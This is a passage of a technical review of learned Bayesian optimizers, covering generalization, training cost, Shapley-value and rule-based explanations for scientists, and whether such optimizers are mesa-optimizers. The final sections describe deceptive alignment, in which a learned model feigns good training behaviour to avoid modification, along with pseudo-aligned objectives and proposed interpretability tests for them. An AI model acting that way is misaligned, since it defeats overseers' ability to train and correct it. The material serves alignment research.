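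*IQS-BO* instead trains on as many function shapes as possible. To check how far the network can generalize beyond them, the researchers measured each function's number of local peaks and its smoothness, which is zero for functions with jumps and higher for smoother ones. The narrower training set, made only of Gaussian-process functions, has smoothness values clustered around 1.5, and only two of the ten test problems fall within its range. The wider set covers all of them except Ackley.

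The researchers then tested the networks on 24 standard benchmark functions and 12 more chosen to lie outside both training sets. The network with the wider training had lower average regret than the BoTorch program in 60 to 74 percent of runs. The network with the narrower training did about as well as BoTorch, although its training had included almost nothing like these functions. Both results suggest that the networks can work on unfamiliar functions.

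However, two properties can't fully describe a function, and all 36 functions had three variables. The network's clearest limits are that it can't run on a different number of variables and that its performance collapsed when the batch size changed from 2 to 50.

Such limits can also make a competing method look weaker than it is. *IQS-BO* reports that its network beat ZeroShotOpt in 78 percent of paired runs with 10 starting results and 93 percent with 40. But ZeroShotOpt had trained on runs of at most 50 experiments, done one at a time, while the runs with 40 starting results reached 100 experiments, done two at a time. This mismatch may explain part of the increase from 78 to 93 percent.

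By contrast, FunBO's Ackley rule beat EI and FSAF in a small test. Aglietti and colleagues adapted the rule to functions with shifts of up to 0.1, then tested it on functions with shifts of up to 0.3. All the functions were versions of Ackley, so the test shows that the rule tolerates larger shifts but doesn't show whether it tolerates new shapes.

### When training pays for itself

The cost of a learned rule depends on how often someone has to train it again.

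| System | Cost of training | When it needs new training |
|---|---|---|
| *IQS-BO*, 3 or 4 variables | 2.7 to 6.1 hours on one H100 GPU | Different number of variables or a much larger batch |
| *IQS-BO*, 20 to 200 variables | About 6 hours on four H200 GPUs | Same |
| MetaBO | 30 minutes to 10 hours on one GPU and ten processors | New family of problems |
| FunBO | 48 hours on about 500 processors, plus five copies of a language model | New family, if the user wants a specialized rule |
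| ZeroShotOpt | About 150,000 processor-hours, then 3 days on four H100 GPUs | More than 20 variables or 50 experiments |

ZeroShotOpt took by far the most resources to produce, but its developers have released it, so users can try it without training anything. FunBO's general rule is even easier to try, since it fits on one line.

MetaBO needs little computing, but its training tasks may be hard to obtain. The recorded data for support vector machines covered 144 settings on each of 35 training datasets, or 5,040 results. It makes sense to use such results if they already exist, but not to run thousands of new experiments to save a dozen later.

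A learned rule is therefore most attractive to someone who repeatedly solves the same kind of problem and has a good simulator or a large archive, as with the pendulum. It is also attractive for large batches, where the network in *IQS-BO* had its clearest advantage. A few hours on one GPU probably cost less than a single experiment in many materials laboratories, so even a small saving could cover the expense.

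For a single campaign with a few variables, a smooth response and little starting data, a Gaussian process with LogEI is still a sensible choice. If it performs poorly, the results above suggest adding candidates close to the best settings so far, or replacing the Gaussian process with a pretrained surrogate such as TabPFN, before training a new rule. Both changes take less effort than training, and both still use a hand-written rule to choose the next experiment. A laboratory with data from past campaigns can also replay them with each option, which would be more informative than another team's average over test functions.

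## Explaining recommendations to scientists

In a laboratory, unlike in a benchmark, a chemist has to agree to an experiment before it is run. The chemist will usually want to know why the optimizer proposed this experiment instead of the one the chemist had in mind, and whether it is meant to explore new options or refine a good recipe. Yu and colleagues warn that experts may find automated choices implausible. They suggest letting experts step in at every round, only when the surrogate is very uncertain, or only when many candidates score about the same.

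With the upper confidence bound (UCB), we can partly explain why the program chose one candidate over another by comparing their predicted results and uncertainties. Suppose the chemist prefers candidate A from the earlier example, which scores 1.2, but the program picks B, which scores 1.4. B's predicted result is 0.3 lower than A's and its uncertainty is 0.5 higher, so the program is exploring. However, this explanation doesn't involve temperatures or catalyst loadings, which are the terms chemists think in.

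### Dividing a score among the variables

Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, introduced ShapleyBO, which divides a candidate's score among the variables. It uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to split a payoff among players who earned it together. In ShapleyBO the players are the variables, and the payoff is the amount by which the proposed experiment's score exceeds the average score in the search space. The calculation has four steps:

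1. Average the score over the whole search space.
2. Fix one variable at its proposed value, average over the others, and note the change.
3. Fix the next variable and note the further change, until all of them are fixed.
4. Repeat this for every order of the variables, and average the changes for each variable.

The order matters because variables interact. For example, a catalyst may help only at high temperature, so the change attributed to it depends on whether the temperature has already been set.

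Suppose B is a recipe with two variables, and the surrogate gives these averages:

| Fixed at B's value | Average mean μ | Average deviation σ | Average UCB, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Catalyst loading | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Fixing the temperature raises the average UCB by 0.3 if it is fixed first and by 0.6 if it is fixed after the loading. The temperature's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the loading, and the two Shapley values add up to the full difference of 0.7 between B and the average recipe.

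Shapley values are also linear: if a score is a sum, each variable's share of the score is the sum of its shares of the parts. UCB is μ + κσ, so for every variable

share of UCB = share of μ + κ × share of σ

| | Predicted result | Uncertainty | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Catalyst loading | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The program chose this temperature because it predicts good results there, and this loading because it has little data on it. A chemist who has already tried that loading in work that never reached the database has a specific reason to object.

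A chemist could wrongly conclude from the zero in the table that the loading doesn't affect the result. The loading lowers the average predicted result by 0.1 when the temperature is free and raises it by 0.1 at the proposed temperature, so the two effects cancel. The values also depend on the search space. If someone widens the allowed temperatures to include many useless ones, the average recipe gets worse and the temperature's share grows, even if the program still proposes the same experiment.

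An exact calculation for 20 variables would need more than a million combinations, so ShapleyBO estimates the shares from random recipes and random orders. The estimated shares don't add up exactly to the known total. Rodemann and colleagues accept the estimate if this error is smaller than the smallest gap between two variables' shares, because correcting it couldn't change how the variables rank. In the example, the UCB shares differ by 0.20, so an error of 0.05 would be acceptable.

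The researchers checked the method on functions whose structure they had built in. In one, the first of two variables controlled most of the measurement noise and the second had more influence on the result. The acquisition function had a third term that penalized noise. The variables' computed contributions matched this structure. On average, the first variable contributed 87 to avoiding noise and the second practically zero, while they contributed 48 and 158, respectively, to the predicted result.

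### A simulated human with an exosuit

Rodemann and colleagues then tested whether Shapley values can help someone decide when to overrule the optimizer. Their example is a soft exosuit, a wearable device that supports the back, with one setting for help while lifting and another for lowering. In an earlier study, 15 people had lifted a small load with different settings and said which they preferred. The researchers used these answers to estimate how much each person would like any pair of settings.

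No person took part in the new test. A second Bayesian optimizer played the human, with 90 data points of prior knowledge and a stronger preference for exploration. The main optimizer started with three points. The five agents differed only in when the simulated human's proposal replaced the optimizer's:

| Agent | When the human's proposal is used |
|---|---|
| Optimizer alone | Never |
| Human alone | Always |
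| Team with a fixed schedule | Every second experiment |
| Team that checks settings | When the ratio of the two proposed settings is unusual |
| Team that checks Shapley values | When the ratio of their shares of the predicted result is unusual |

A ratio is "unusual" if it is more than twice or less than half the simulated human's own average. For example, if lifting help typically contributes 1.5 times as much as lowering help in the human's model, the last team accepts proposals with a ratio between 0.75 and 3.

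Over 40 simulated rounds of ten experiments, the team that checked Shapley values did best on average for all 15 people, and the advantage was statistically significant for ten of them. But every team did worse than the optimizer alone when the simulated human had far less prior knowledge, so the researchers conclude that the human needs to know something the optimizer doesn't.

The study shows that Shapley values can be a useful signal for handing control to a better-informed partner. It doesn't show that people understand them, because the simulated human only compared two ratios. This rule can also fail. In the reaction example, the loading's share of the predicted result is zero, so the ratio of temperature to loading is undefined. The rule also can't distinguish shares of 0.4 and 0.2 from shares of −0.4 and −0.2, because their ratios are the same, although the first proposal looks good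 and the second looks bad.

*Explainable AI Makes Exoskeletons Understandable—and Ready for Everyday Use* (Theobald, December 2025) reports that the method had been tested only on simulation data and that user studies would come next. MCML (2025), a Munich research center where several of the researchers work, lists more complex functions and more parameters as open challenges.

### Rules for the whole search space

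An engineer who calibrates an engine may see only the final recommendation and want to know which settings are safe to adjust. *Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2024) introduces TNTRules, short for "Tune-No-Tune Rules", for this situation. After the run, the program samples random settings from the whole search space and uses the surrogate to predict a mean μ and standard deviation σ at each. It groups similar points, merging two groups only if their predicted means vary little. Each group becomes a rule such as "if the temperature is between 85 and 95 °C and the loading between 1.5 and 2.5 percent, the yield should be between 0.5 and 1.0". The limits on the predicted outcome are the smallest μ − 2σ and the largest μ + 2σ in the group. The program then ranks the rules, drops the less useful ones, and lists which variables to adjust and which to leave alone.

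A box can describe a group poorly. If good yields need either high temperature and a short time or low temperature and a long time, a box around both also contains high temperature with a long time, which may ruin the product. Smaller groups reduce this problem but produce more rules, and one example about tuning a neural network already had 22 rules. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the group size automatically to balance such trade-offs. In their tests, TNTRules described the surrogate more accurately than three other rule-based methods, but the tests did not involve users.

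These rules describe the surrogate, not the acquisition function, so an engineer can use them to see where good results are likely but not why the program proposed a particular experiment. They would work unchanged with MetaBO, because its surrogate is an ordinary Gaussian process.

### Letting the expert choose

Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023), in *Looping in the Human*, built explanations into the choice itself. Their system, CoExBO, first has the expert compare pairs of random recipes, 100 in their experiments, and learns a model of the expert's beliefs. Each round then has four steps:

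1. The program proposes one experiment with ordinary UCB and a second with a UCB that also uses the expert's beliefs.
2. It shows the Shapley values of both, and maps of the surrogate and the belief model for the two most important variables.
3. The expert picks one, and the laboratory runs it.
4. The program updates the surrogate and estimates the probability that the expert picked the better one.

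The second proposal averages the surrogate's prediction and the expert's belief, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. The expert's weight also cannot exceed 1/(1 + γt²) at experiment t. The researchers used a γ of 0.01, which limits the weight to a half at the 10th experiment and a tenth at the 30th. The two proposals therefore converge, and Adachi and colleagues prove that even bad advice does no harm in the long run. That guarantee doesn't help in a short campaign, where a few bad choices could use up much of the budget.

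Four battery researchers used the system in two tasks to search for the most conductive electrolyte mixture. One task used a well-known family of mixtures, and the other used a family new to all four. The results came from formulas fitted to laboratory data, so no new experiments were needed. With explanations, the researchers picked the better of the two proposals more often, and the search was faster than with eight other methods. Without explanations, their accuracy fluctuated in later rounds, when the two proposals were hard to tell apart.

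This is direct evidence that explanations can help scientists choose, though it comes from only four people. We also can't tell which part of the explanations helped, because they combined maps, Shapley values and feedback on earlier choices. One participant initially relied heavily on the program's suggestions, and another kept trusting their own preferences even as the surrogate improved. Adachi and colleagues noticed that the experts tended to expect insight into the whole scientific process, which a surrogate fitted to a few dozen results can't provide.

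### What user studies have measured

Studies with working scientists are rare. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed methods for explaining Bayesian optimization and found that only CoExBO had been tested with people. The paper's own study is much larger than CoExBO's, but its 213 participants were members of the public who adjusted a virtual egg cooker.

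Each participant cooked three eggs without explanations and then three different eggs with explanations, with up to five attempts per egg. The share of perfectly soft-boiled eggs rose from 29 to 54 percent. The format of the explanation, whether a bar chart, a list of rules or a sentence, made no significant difference. Participants also reported more trust and better understanding.

The block without explanations always came first, so practice may account for some of the gain, although the researchers varied the eggs to limit this. The explanations also revealed part of the answer. For an ostrich egg, the program recommended a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8 when the correct value was 0.7, and the explanation gave a range of 0.6 to 0.7. A participant could use that range without understanding anything about the optimizer. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' success may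 have influenced how well they thought they understood the system.

Scientists can also miss good results by overruling the program. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a comparison between a Bayesian optimizer and 50 expert chemists on a reaction with recorded yields. The optimizer found the best conditions within 50 experiments, while none of the chemists found them in 100. A chemist who rejected every proposal that clashed with intuition might have rejected the steps that led there. The exosuit rule similarly accepts a proposal only if its Shapley values resemble what the human already believes, which saves experiments when the belief is right but can block a discovery when it is wrong.

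### Asking a learned rule for its reasons

Shapley values can divide the output of any numerical function among its inputs, so they can split a neural network's score among temperature, loading and the other variables just as they split UCB. The division into predicted result and uncertainty is harder to transfer, because it relies on UCB being a sum of the two. Even expected improvement (EI) doesn't meet this condition. Both terms of its formula contain the mean and the standard deviation, so we can't call one "refining" and the other "exploring".

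We can still get a split for EI by treating the mean and the deviation as the players. Suppose the chemist asks why the program chose B instead of A. We calculate EI for both candidates and for two hypothetical ones that combine the mean of one with the deviation of the other:

| | A's deviation, 0.1 | B's deviation, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A's mean, 1.1 | 0.108 | 0.293 |
| B's mean, 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.153 |

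Averaged over the two orders, moving from A's mean to B's lowers the score by 0.124, and moving from A's deviation to B's raises it by 0.168. B scores about 0.04 higher because its greater uncertainty more than makes up for its lower predicted result.

The same calculation works for any score with the mean and deviation among its inputs, including the version of MetaBO without location, and takes four passes through the network. However, training may never have included candidates like the hypothetical ones, so the network's scores for them could be arbitrary. If the network also receives the location, location becomes a third player. Its share might be large because the training tasks had their optima in that region, or because tests there reveal a lot about the function. The Shapley value would be the same in both cases, so the chemist would learn that the location raised the score, but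 not why.

Some networks, such as one version of the network in *IQS-BO*, have no surrogate, so their choices can't be explained by a surrogate's mean or deviation. A program could fit a Gaussian process to the same data and report that the chosen experiment has high uncertainty under it. That may describe the choice well, but the network never used that uncertainty. It is especially tempting to mistake such a description for how the network made the choice with Maraval and colleagues' transformer, which outputs a separate prediction alongside each score.

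A policy that plans ahead may also choose an experiment to prepare for later ones, so asking whether it is exploring or refining can miss the reason. In Huang and colleagues' pendulum task, Shapley values could show how much the strength of an early push contributed to the push's score, but not that the push prepares for later measurements. When a scientist asks why such a policy didn't choose their experiment, a better explanation would come from simulating many runs that start with each of the two experiments and comparing how they end. This requires a good simulator, which most chemists don't have.

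### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the computation that produced the choice, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as GPT-3.5's mistaken description of EvolCAF's function was. It is safer to use a language model only to put computed rules into sentences, as the researchers did with GPT-4 in the egg study. They then checked each sentence for errors.

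Even computed explanations may be only approximately faithful. To save time, CoExBO divides a quantity slightly different from UCB among the variables. When it averages over the free variables, it uses the square root of the average variance instead of the average standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.2 in half of the search space and 1.0 in the other half, the average is 0.6, but CoExBO's substitute is 0.72. The two are equal once every variable is fixed, so the total score is right, but each variable's share can differ. Refitting the surrogate could also change the shares. In the 2025 version of their paper, Rodemann and colleagues leave measuring how much Shapley values vary with the kernel, the noise and the random seed to future work.

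A faithful explanation of a score can also mislead if the predictions behind the score are wrong. ShapleyBO's split would be exact for UCB with Iwata's kernel, which is trained to make searches succeed. But if training has halved every predicted standard deviation, as in the earlier example, the program would correctly report that B isn't uncertain enough to outscore A, although B's true uncertainty is twice what the model predicts. Users therefore also need to know whether the predictions are calibrated.

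Scientists can test an explanation by changing the data and checking whether the choice changes as the explanation implies. In the reaction example, uncertainty about the catalyst loading was a main reason for choosing B. A scientist could add a made-up result at the same loading but a different temperature, equal to what the surrogate predicts there. With the kernel settings held fixed, this leaves every predicted mean unchanged and lowers the uncertainty nearby. If the explanation is right, B's acquisition value should fall substantially. The test needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works on a network without a surrogate, as long as a separate Gaussian process supplies the made-up result. If adding such results changes the network's choices in the way the Gaussian process predicts, "it is exploring" is at least a reliable summary of the network's behavior.

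We don't know whether scientists would notice an unfaithful explanation. The egg study used only truthful explanations, and the battery study compared giving explanations with giving none. A more informative study would give some scientists real Shapley values and others equally convincing false ones, then count how often each group overruled a good proposal or accepted a bad one.

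## Is a learned optimizer a mesa-optimizer?

Shapley values can show that a candidate's location raised its score, but not whether the score tracks good results or something that was merely correlated with them in training. AI safety researchers worry about a version of this problem in which training produces a mesa-optimizer, a model that runs its own search in pursuit of a goal nobody chose. Learned Bayesian optimizers look like obvious examples, because they are trained specifically to optimize.

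### What the term means

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Whether a system qualifies depends on the procedure it runs, not on what its behavior achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching.

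An ordinary Bayesian optimization program is an optimizer under this definition. It searches through settings for the one with the highest expected improvement (EI), and the formula for EI is in its code. It isn't a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote both the search and the objective.

Training is also an optimizer, since it searches for good network parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the score it uses to compare parameters the base objective. For MetaBO, the base objective is the total reward over a run. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective.

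Nobody writes the mesa-objective, and training compares networks by their outputs, so the mesa-objective only needs to favor the same outputs as the base objective on the training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that learned to reach red things would earn the same reward in those mazes as one that learned to reach doors, but in a maze with blue doors and red objects, it would go to the red objects. They call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

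### The argument that learned optimizers are literal cases

The argument has four premises:

1. Training searches for network parameters that score well on a base objective.
2. In use, the trained network picks settings that lead to high results, even on functions it has never seen.
3. It does so by searching through settings with an objective represented inside it.
4. Training checked only the network's choices, so this objective may differ from the base objective.

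The first premise is true of every network in this field, and the second is true of the good ones. The fourth is plausible for any network that satisfies the third. But the third doesn't follow from the second, and it is the premise that needs evidence.

In the reaction example, EI always peaked 0.89 length scales away after a single result at 60 °C. A program that computes EI at many temperatures and picks the one with the highest EI will find that point. A network that had stored 0.89 would propose the same temperature without comparing any options. With more data, no single number is enough, but a large collection of such rules might still do well, and regret curves wouldn't distinguish it from a search.

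### Meta-optimization and mesa-optimization

Hubinger and colleagues also seem to exclude learned optimizers explicitly. They distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, where the assigned task is itself to optimize, as in their example of a system that learns to tune another system's training. They accept that such a system can produce a learned optimizer, but write that this is "not the form of learned optimization that we are interested in". In mesa-optimization, the assigned task can be anything, and the trained model ends up searching because searching helps with that task.

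By that standard, MetaBO and its relatives belong on the "meta" side. People asked for an optimizer and got one.

However, the same paper cites learned optimizers as evidence that a network could learn to search internally. Its example is a 2016 project by Marcin Andrychowicz and others, in which recurrent networks learned to optimize. Several of the same researchers then helped build Chen and colleagues' recurrent black-box optimizer. The related-work section adds that meta-learning can also make use of mesa-optimization, and describes two projects in which recurrent networks apparently learned their own learning procedures. Hubinger and colleagues thought this research came closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other work that existed in 2019.

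These passages are compatible if "meta" describes the assignment and "mesa" describes what the trained network does internally. A network can then be both. The distinction still affects which problem we should worry about. Hubinger and colleagues name two: a system may optimize when nobody wanted it to, or it may optimize for the wrong objective. The first mostly doesn't matter for a Bayesian optimizer, since its users want it to optimize. The second, which they call the inner alignment problem, is just as possible whether or not people asked for an optimizer.

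### Applying the definition to each kind of system

When a learned surrogate is combined with EI, the objective is a formula, ordinary code does the searching, and the network only predicts. The network could still run some optimization internally to make its predictions, just as conventional software searches for the length scale that best explains the data, but the objective of that search would be to fit the results well. Iwata's kernel is a less clear case. The formula is still written by hand, but rewards have shaped the predictions that go into it, so part of the effective objective is learned.

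In MetaBO, the network scores one candidate at a time, and hand-written code searches for the highest score. The network can't compare candidates or work through what later experiments might show, so it has practically nothing to search through. Together, the network and the code do fit the definition of an optimizer, with the learned score as its objective. Whether to call it a mesa-optimizer depends on whether we count the hand-written search as part of what training produced. Either way, the learned objective may differ from the base objective.

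Hubinger and colleagues call this design "hard-coded optimization" and see it as a possible safeguard, because a network that already has a search procedure gains less from developing its own. They also suggest training the network directly to predict the base objective. Training would then favor accurate predictions even when inaccurate ones would lead to better choices. MetaBO's training does the opposite, because its reward depends only on the choices. FSAF comes closer to the suggestion because it trains its scores as forecasts of future reward. *IQS-BO* trains its network by comparing the network's probabilities with known correct answers. Hubinger and colleagues warn that even this kind of training doesn't fully determine how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

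MetaBO's network also lacks the requirements for deceptive alignment, their most worrying scenario. In that scenario, a mesa-optimizer with a different goal performs well in training because it has a model of the base objective and predicts that training will modify the mesa-optimizer if it performs badly. The network keeps no memory from one choice to the next, and its five inputs carry no information about how training works.

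The network in *IQS-BO* has more information because it reads all the results so far, which lets it build a detailed model of the function. But it too scores each candidate independently, and ordinary code compares the scores.

The systems that output a setting directly are the hardest to classify. The recurrent network of Chen and colleagues does this, as does OptFormer when it only imitates. No outside code compares the options, so any comparison would have to happen inside the network. OptFormer's lack of a reward doesn't rule this out. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that mesa-optimizers could arise in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that only predicts the next word.

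Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training would favor internal search. They measure optimization in bits, with one bit for every halving of the options. Training has P bits to spend and N kinds of task to prepare for, each needing a completely different policy. Building a network that performs x bits of search costs f(x). The rest goes into ready-made rules, which the N kinds of task have to share. Each task then gets

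(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose each kind of task needs a different policy, and 10 bits of training produce one bit of internal search, which helps on every task. If those 10 bits went into ready-made rules instead, each of N kinds of task would get only 10/N bits, so search is better once there are more than 10 kinds. This suggests that a network trained on one family of pendulums would rely on rules of thumb, and that ZeroShotOpt, trained on 1.6 million varied functions, was more likely to learn a search. But the first assumption fits poorly here, because EI works tolerably well on a huge range of functions, and a network could do well on all of them with one good approximation to it.

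They also suggest that memory carried over between steps makes internal search easier, and that limited computation per choice makes it harder. The recurrent network has such memory, while a transformer's computation is limited because it has to produce each number of its proposal with a fixed number of layers.

FunBO may be the clearest literal case of a mesa-optimizer. Its search over programs, guided by benchmark scores, found one that scores each candidate in a list with an explicit formula and returns the highest-scoring candidate. The benchmark score is the base objective, and the formula is a plainly different mesa-objective. One objection is that the search started from EI, which already had this structure. Still, the example shows that a mesa-optimizer needn't be opaque, since FunBO's general rule is short enough to read in a minute.

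| System | Source of the objective | What searches for the next experiment | Mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned surrogate with EI | Formula written by people | Ordinary code | No |
| MetaBO, FSAF | Network trained on rewards | Ordinary code | The network, no; the whole program, arguably |
| *IQS-BO* | Network trained on known right answers | Ordinary code | The network, no; the whole program, arguably |
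| FunBO | Formula found by a search | The discovered program | Yes, though people supplied its basic structure |
| Chen and colleagues' recurrent network, OptFormer without re-ranking | Unknown | The network, if anything does | Unknown |

### Evidence that networks can search internally

In their paper, Hubinger and colleagues offered only theoretical reasons to expect mesa-optimizers. Since then, researchers have found optimization inside trained networks in at least two settings.

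The first is prediction. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next item in sequences from simulated physical systems. Every sequence came from a different system, so memorizing one system's behavior was no use. Take a sequence of single numbers, 4, 2, 1, in which each number is Φ times the one before. To predict the next number, the network has to estimate Φ, and a natural measure of error is

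L(Φ) = ½(2 − 4Φ)² + ½(1 − 2Φ)²

At Φ = 0 the slope of L is −10, so a gradient step of size 0.04 moves Φ to 0.4. A second step moves it to 0.48, close to the correct value of 0.5. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can perform such a step on the data it is reading, and found that trained layers did so almost exactly. As sequences got longer, standard transformers with three and seven layers improved in nearly the same way as three and seven steps of a related, faster algorithm.

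The researchers call this mesa-optimization and stress that they trained the networks only to predict. In earlier work, including their own, training explicitly required the network to learn new tasks from examples. Learned Bayesian optimizers are closer to that earlier work. It is also debatable whether the objective is "explicitly represented", because the layer computes only the slope of L and never L itself.

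Another experiment by the same group produced something close to a small pseudo-aligned optimizer. They gave the trained transformers a different task, a list of inputs and answers in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃, y₃. The networks had learned to treat each item as the cause of the next, so they fitted the three correct pairs, such as x₁ and y₁, but also two meaningless ones, y₁ with x₂ and y₂ with x₃. The internal optimization still worked, but it fitted the wrong set of examples, which made the predictions worse.

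The second setting is planning, which is closer to choosing experiments. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. They required three things before they would call its behavior planning: the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They looked for each in turn:

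- They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from the network's internal values whether a box would later leave a given square, and in which direction. These did far better than probes that saw only the board.
- They watched the decoded plans develop. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. When it had to stand still for five moves and could keep computing, the plans became more accurate.
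- They changed the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then altered the final layer's internal values to favor the long route. The player took it in 98.8 percent of cases in the first set, and pushed the box along it in 80.6 percent in the second. With random alterations of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

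*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the procedure in the weights of a similar network. Certain groups of internal values, called path channels, each store future moves in one direction. Small filters extend a path by a square or so at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Deleting the stored contents of the path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the remaining channels.

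They conclude that mesa-optimizers that act toward goals exist. They don't count von Oswald and colleagues' transformers among them, because fitting a regression isn't acting. They also found a mismatch between the training objective and the network's own objective. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every move, but the values in the network's path channels ignore a path's length. The network usually takes short routes anyway, because its search completes them first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. They consider the mismatch benign.

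Transformers can also learn to look ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that searches a graph by looking 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. It proves that training can find this solution if the examples are carefully chosen and include the intermediate steps. A fixed number of layers therefore doesn't rule out internal search. However, optimizer records contain only the chosen experiments and their results, not the intermediate steps.

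### Nobody seems to have looked inside a learned Bayesian optimizer

No published study appears to test a learned Bayesian optimizer for internal search, and the closest work answers other questions. Huang and colleagues used a decoder to recover the positions of hidden sources from POLAR's internal values, which shows what information was available. *IQS-BO* uses its network's choices to infer how much the network explores. Volpp and colleagues inferred MetaBO's strategies from its behavior on toy functions.

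The three steps used for Sokoban would also apply to a network like Chen and colleagues'. A researcher would first check whether the network's internal values contain settings that it evaluates but doesn't propose, along with their predicted results. If so, the researcher would then check whether the preferred setting improves from layer to layer or from one memory update to the next. Finally, the researcher would raise the predicted result of a rejected setting and see whether the network then proposes it.

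Finding these values would be harder than in Sokoban. The Sokoban network keeps a separate set of values for each square of the board, so researchers knew where to look for plans about that square. A network that reads a list of recipes and yields does not have this layout. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns of a large gap between explaining a behavior in a small language model and explaining planning in the most advanced ones. But many learned Bayesian optimizers are small, and a simulator can supply endless test functions with known answers, so they would be relatively good subjects for such a study.

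The researcher would also have to distinguish a search for better predictions from a search through possible experiments. A network that fits a model to the data by internal gradient steps, as von Oswald and colleagues' transformers do, is optimizing its predictions. Ordinary Gaussian-process software does the same. A search through possible experiments would be a stronger sign of a mesa-optimizer with aims of its own.

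### Searching badly or searching for the wrong thing

A learned rule can fail on an unfamiliar function by searching badly, or by searching well for something other than a high result, such as the region where the optima lay in training. Only the second failure is pseudo-alignment. In the maze with blue doors, the first would be an agent that wanders about, and the second would be an agent that heads straight for a red object.

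Regret doesn't distinguish between the two failures. Volpp and colleagues tested MetaBO on functions with larger shifts than in training and recorded how many experiments it needed to reach a given regret. A high number could result from either failure.

The locations of the experiments are more informative than the regret. Suppose the optimum always lay between 0.1 and 0.3 in training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the new function has a hill of height 0.6 at 0.2 and another of height 1.0 at 0.8. Two runs of 20 experiments both end with a best result of 0.59, so both have a regret of 0.41. In the first run, 15 experiments fall between 0.1 and 0.3, where random search would place about 4, and they close in on the top of the lower hill, so the optimizer searched skillfully but on the wrong hill. In the second run, the experiments are scattered because the optimizer searched badly.

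A fuller test could have four steps:

1. Train one network on smooth functions whose optimum always lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Train a second on the same functions with half of them mirrored, so that their optima lie between 0.7 and 0.9.
2. Try both on rougher functions with the optimum still between 0.1 and 0.3. A failure here suggests bad search, since the location is familiar.
3. Try both on smooth functions with a lower hill at 0.2 and a higher one at 0.8, and record where the experiments go.
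4. Repeat the third step, but begin with results that already include 0.95 near the top of the higher hill and cover the lower hill so closely that nothing above 0.6 can be hidden there.

The fourth step is necessary because starting on the left is reasonable for anyone who has seen only the first network's training functions. A network with a wrong expectation should move to the right once the data contradict it. If the network keeps testing the left side, where no result can beat 0.95, then location itself is raising the score.

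With MetaBO, we could measure this effect directly by changing the location and keeping the other four inputs fixed. Suppose that one experiment remains, and the network scores a candidate at 0.2 with a predicted yield of 0.6 higher than one at 0.82 with a predicted yield of 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. Being on the left then outweighs a difference of 0.4 in predicted yield, and the choice can't be meant to help later experiments. Someone could still describe this as a belief that no data can change, but for a network that outputs only scores, such a belief and a preference lead to the same choices.

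An easier version of the test could use Volpp and colleagues' toy functions, since their code is public. In training, a bump of height h at x = 0.2 always meant that the narrow peak was at x = h. A tester could put the peak at x = 1.5 − h instead. With h = 0.65, the peak would be at 0.85. MetaBO should measure −0.35 at the bump and then try x = 0.65, where it would find about −1. Its third and later choices would show whether it starts a sensible search or stays near 0.65.

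Training may be unable to prevent this kind of failure, because it can't separate two targets that always coincide. Mirroring the functions separates location from high results, but only because someone thought to vary location. The rule that Yao and colleagues discovered favored expensive settings, which lay close to the optimum in their test problems. Reversing the cost formula would probably send that rule away from the optimum.

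Yao and colleagues' rule is a few lines of code, and MetaBO's network only scores candidate settings, so either could optimize for the wrong target without any search inside a network. A wrong target is therefore not evidence of a hidden search. To test for one in a network that outputs settings directly, a researcher could look for internal values that encode where the optimum should be and overwrite them with a different location. If the network's choices then moved to the new location and were refined there, even on functions of an unfamiliar shape, that would be good evidence of an internal search whose target people can find and change.

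## Does training on outcomes make experiment selection goal-directed?

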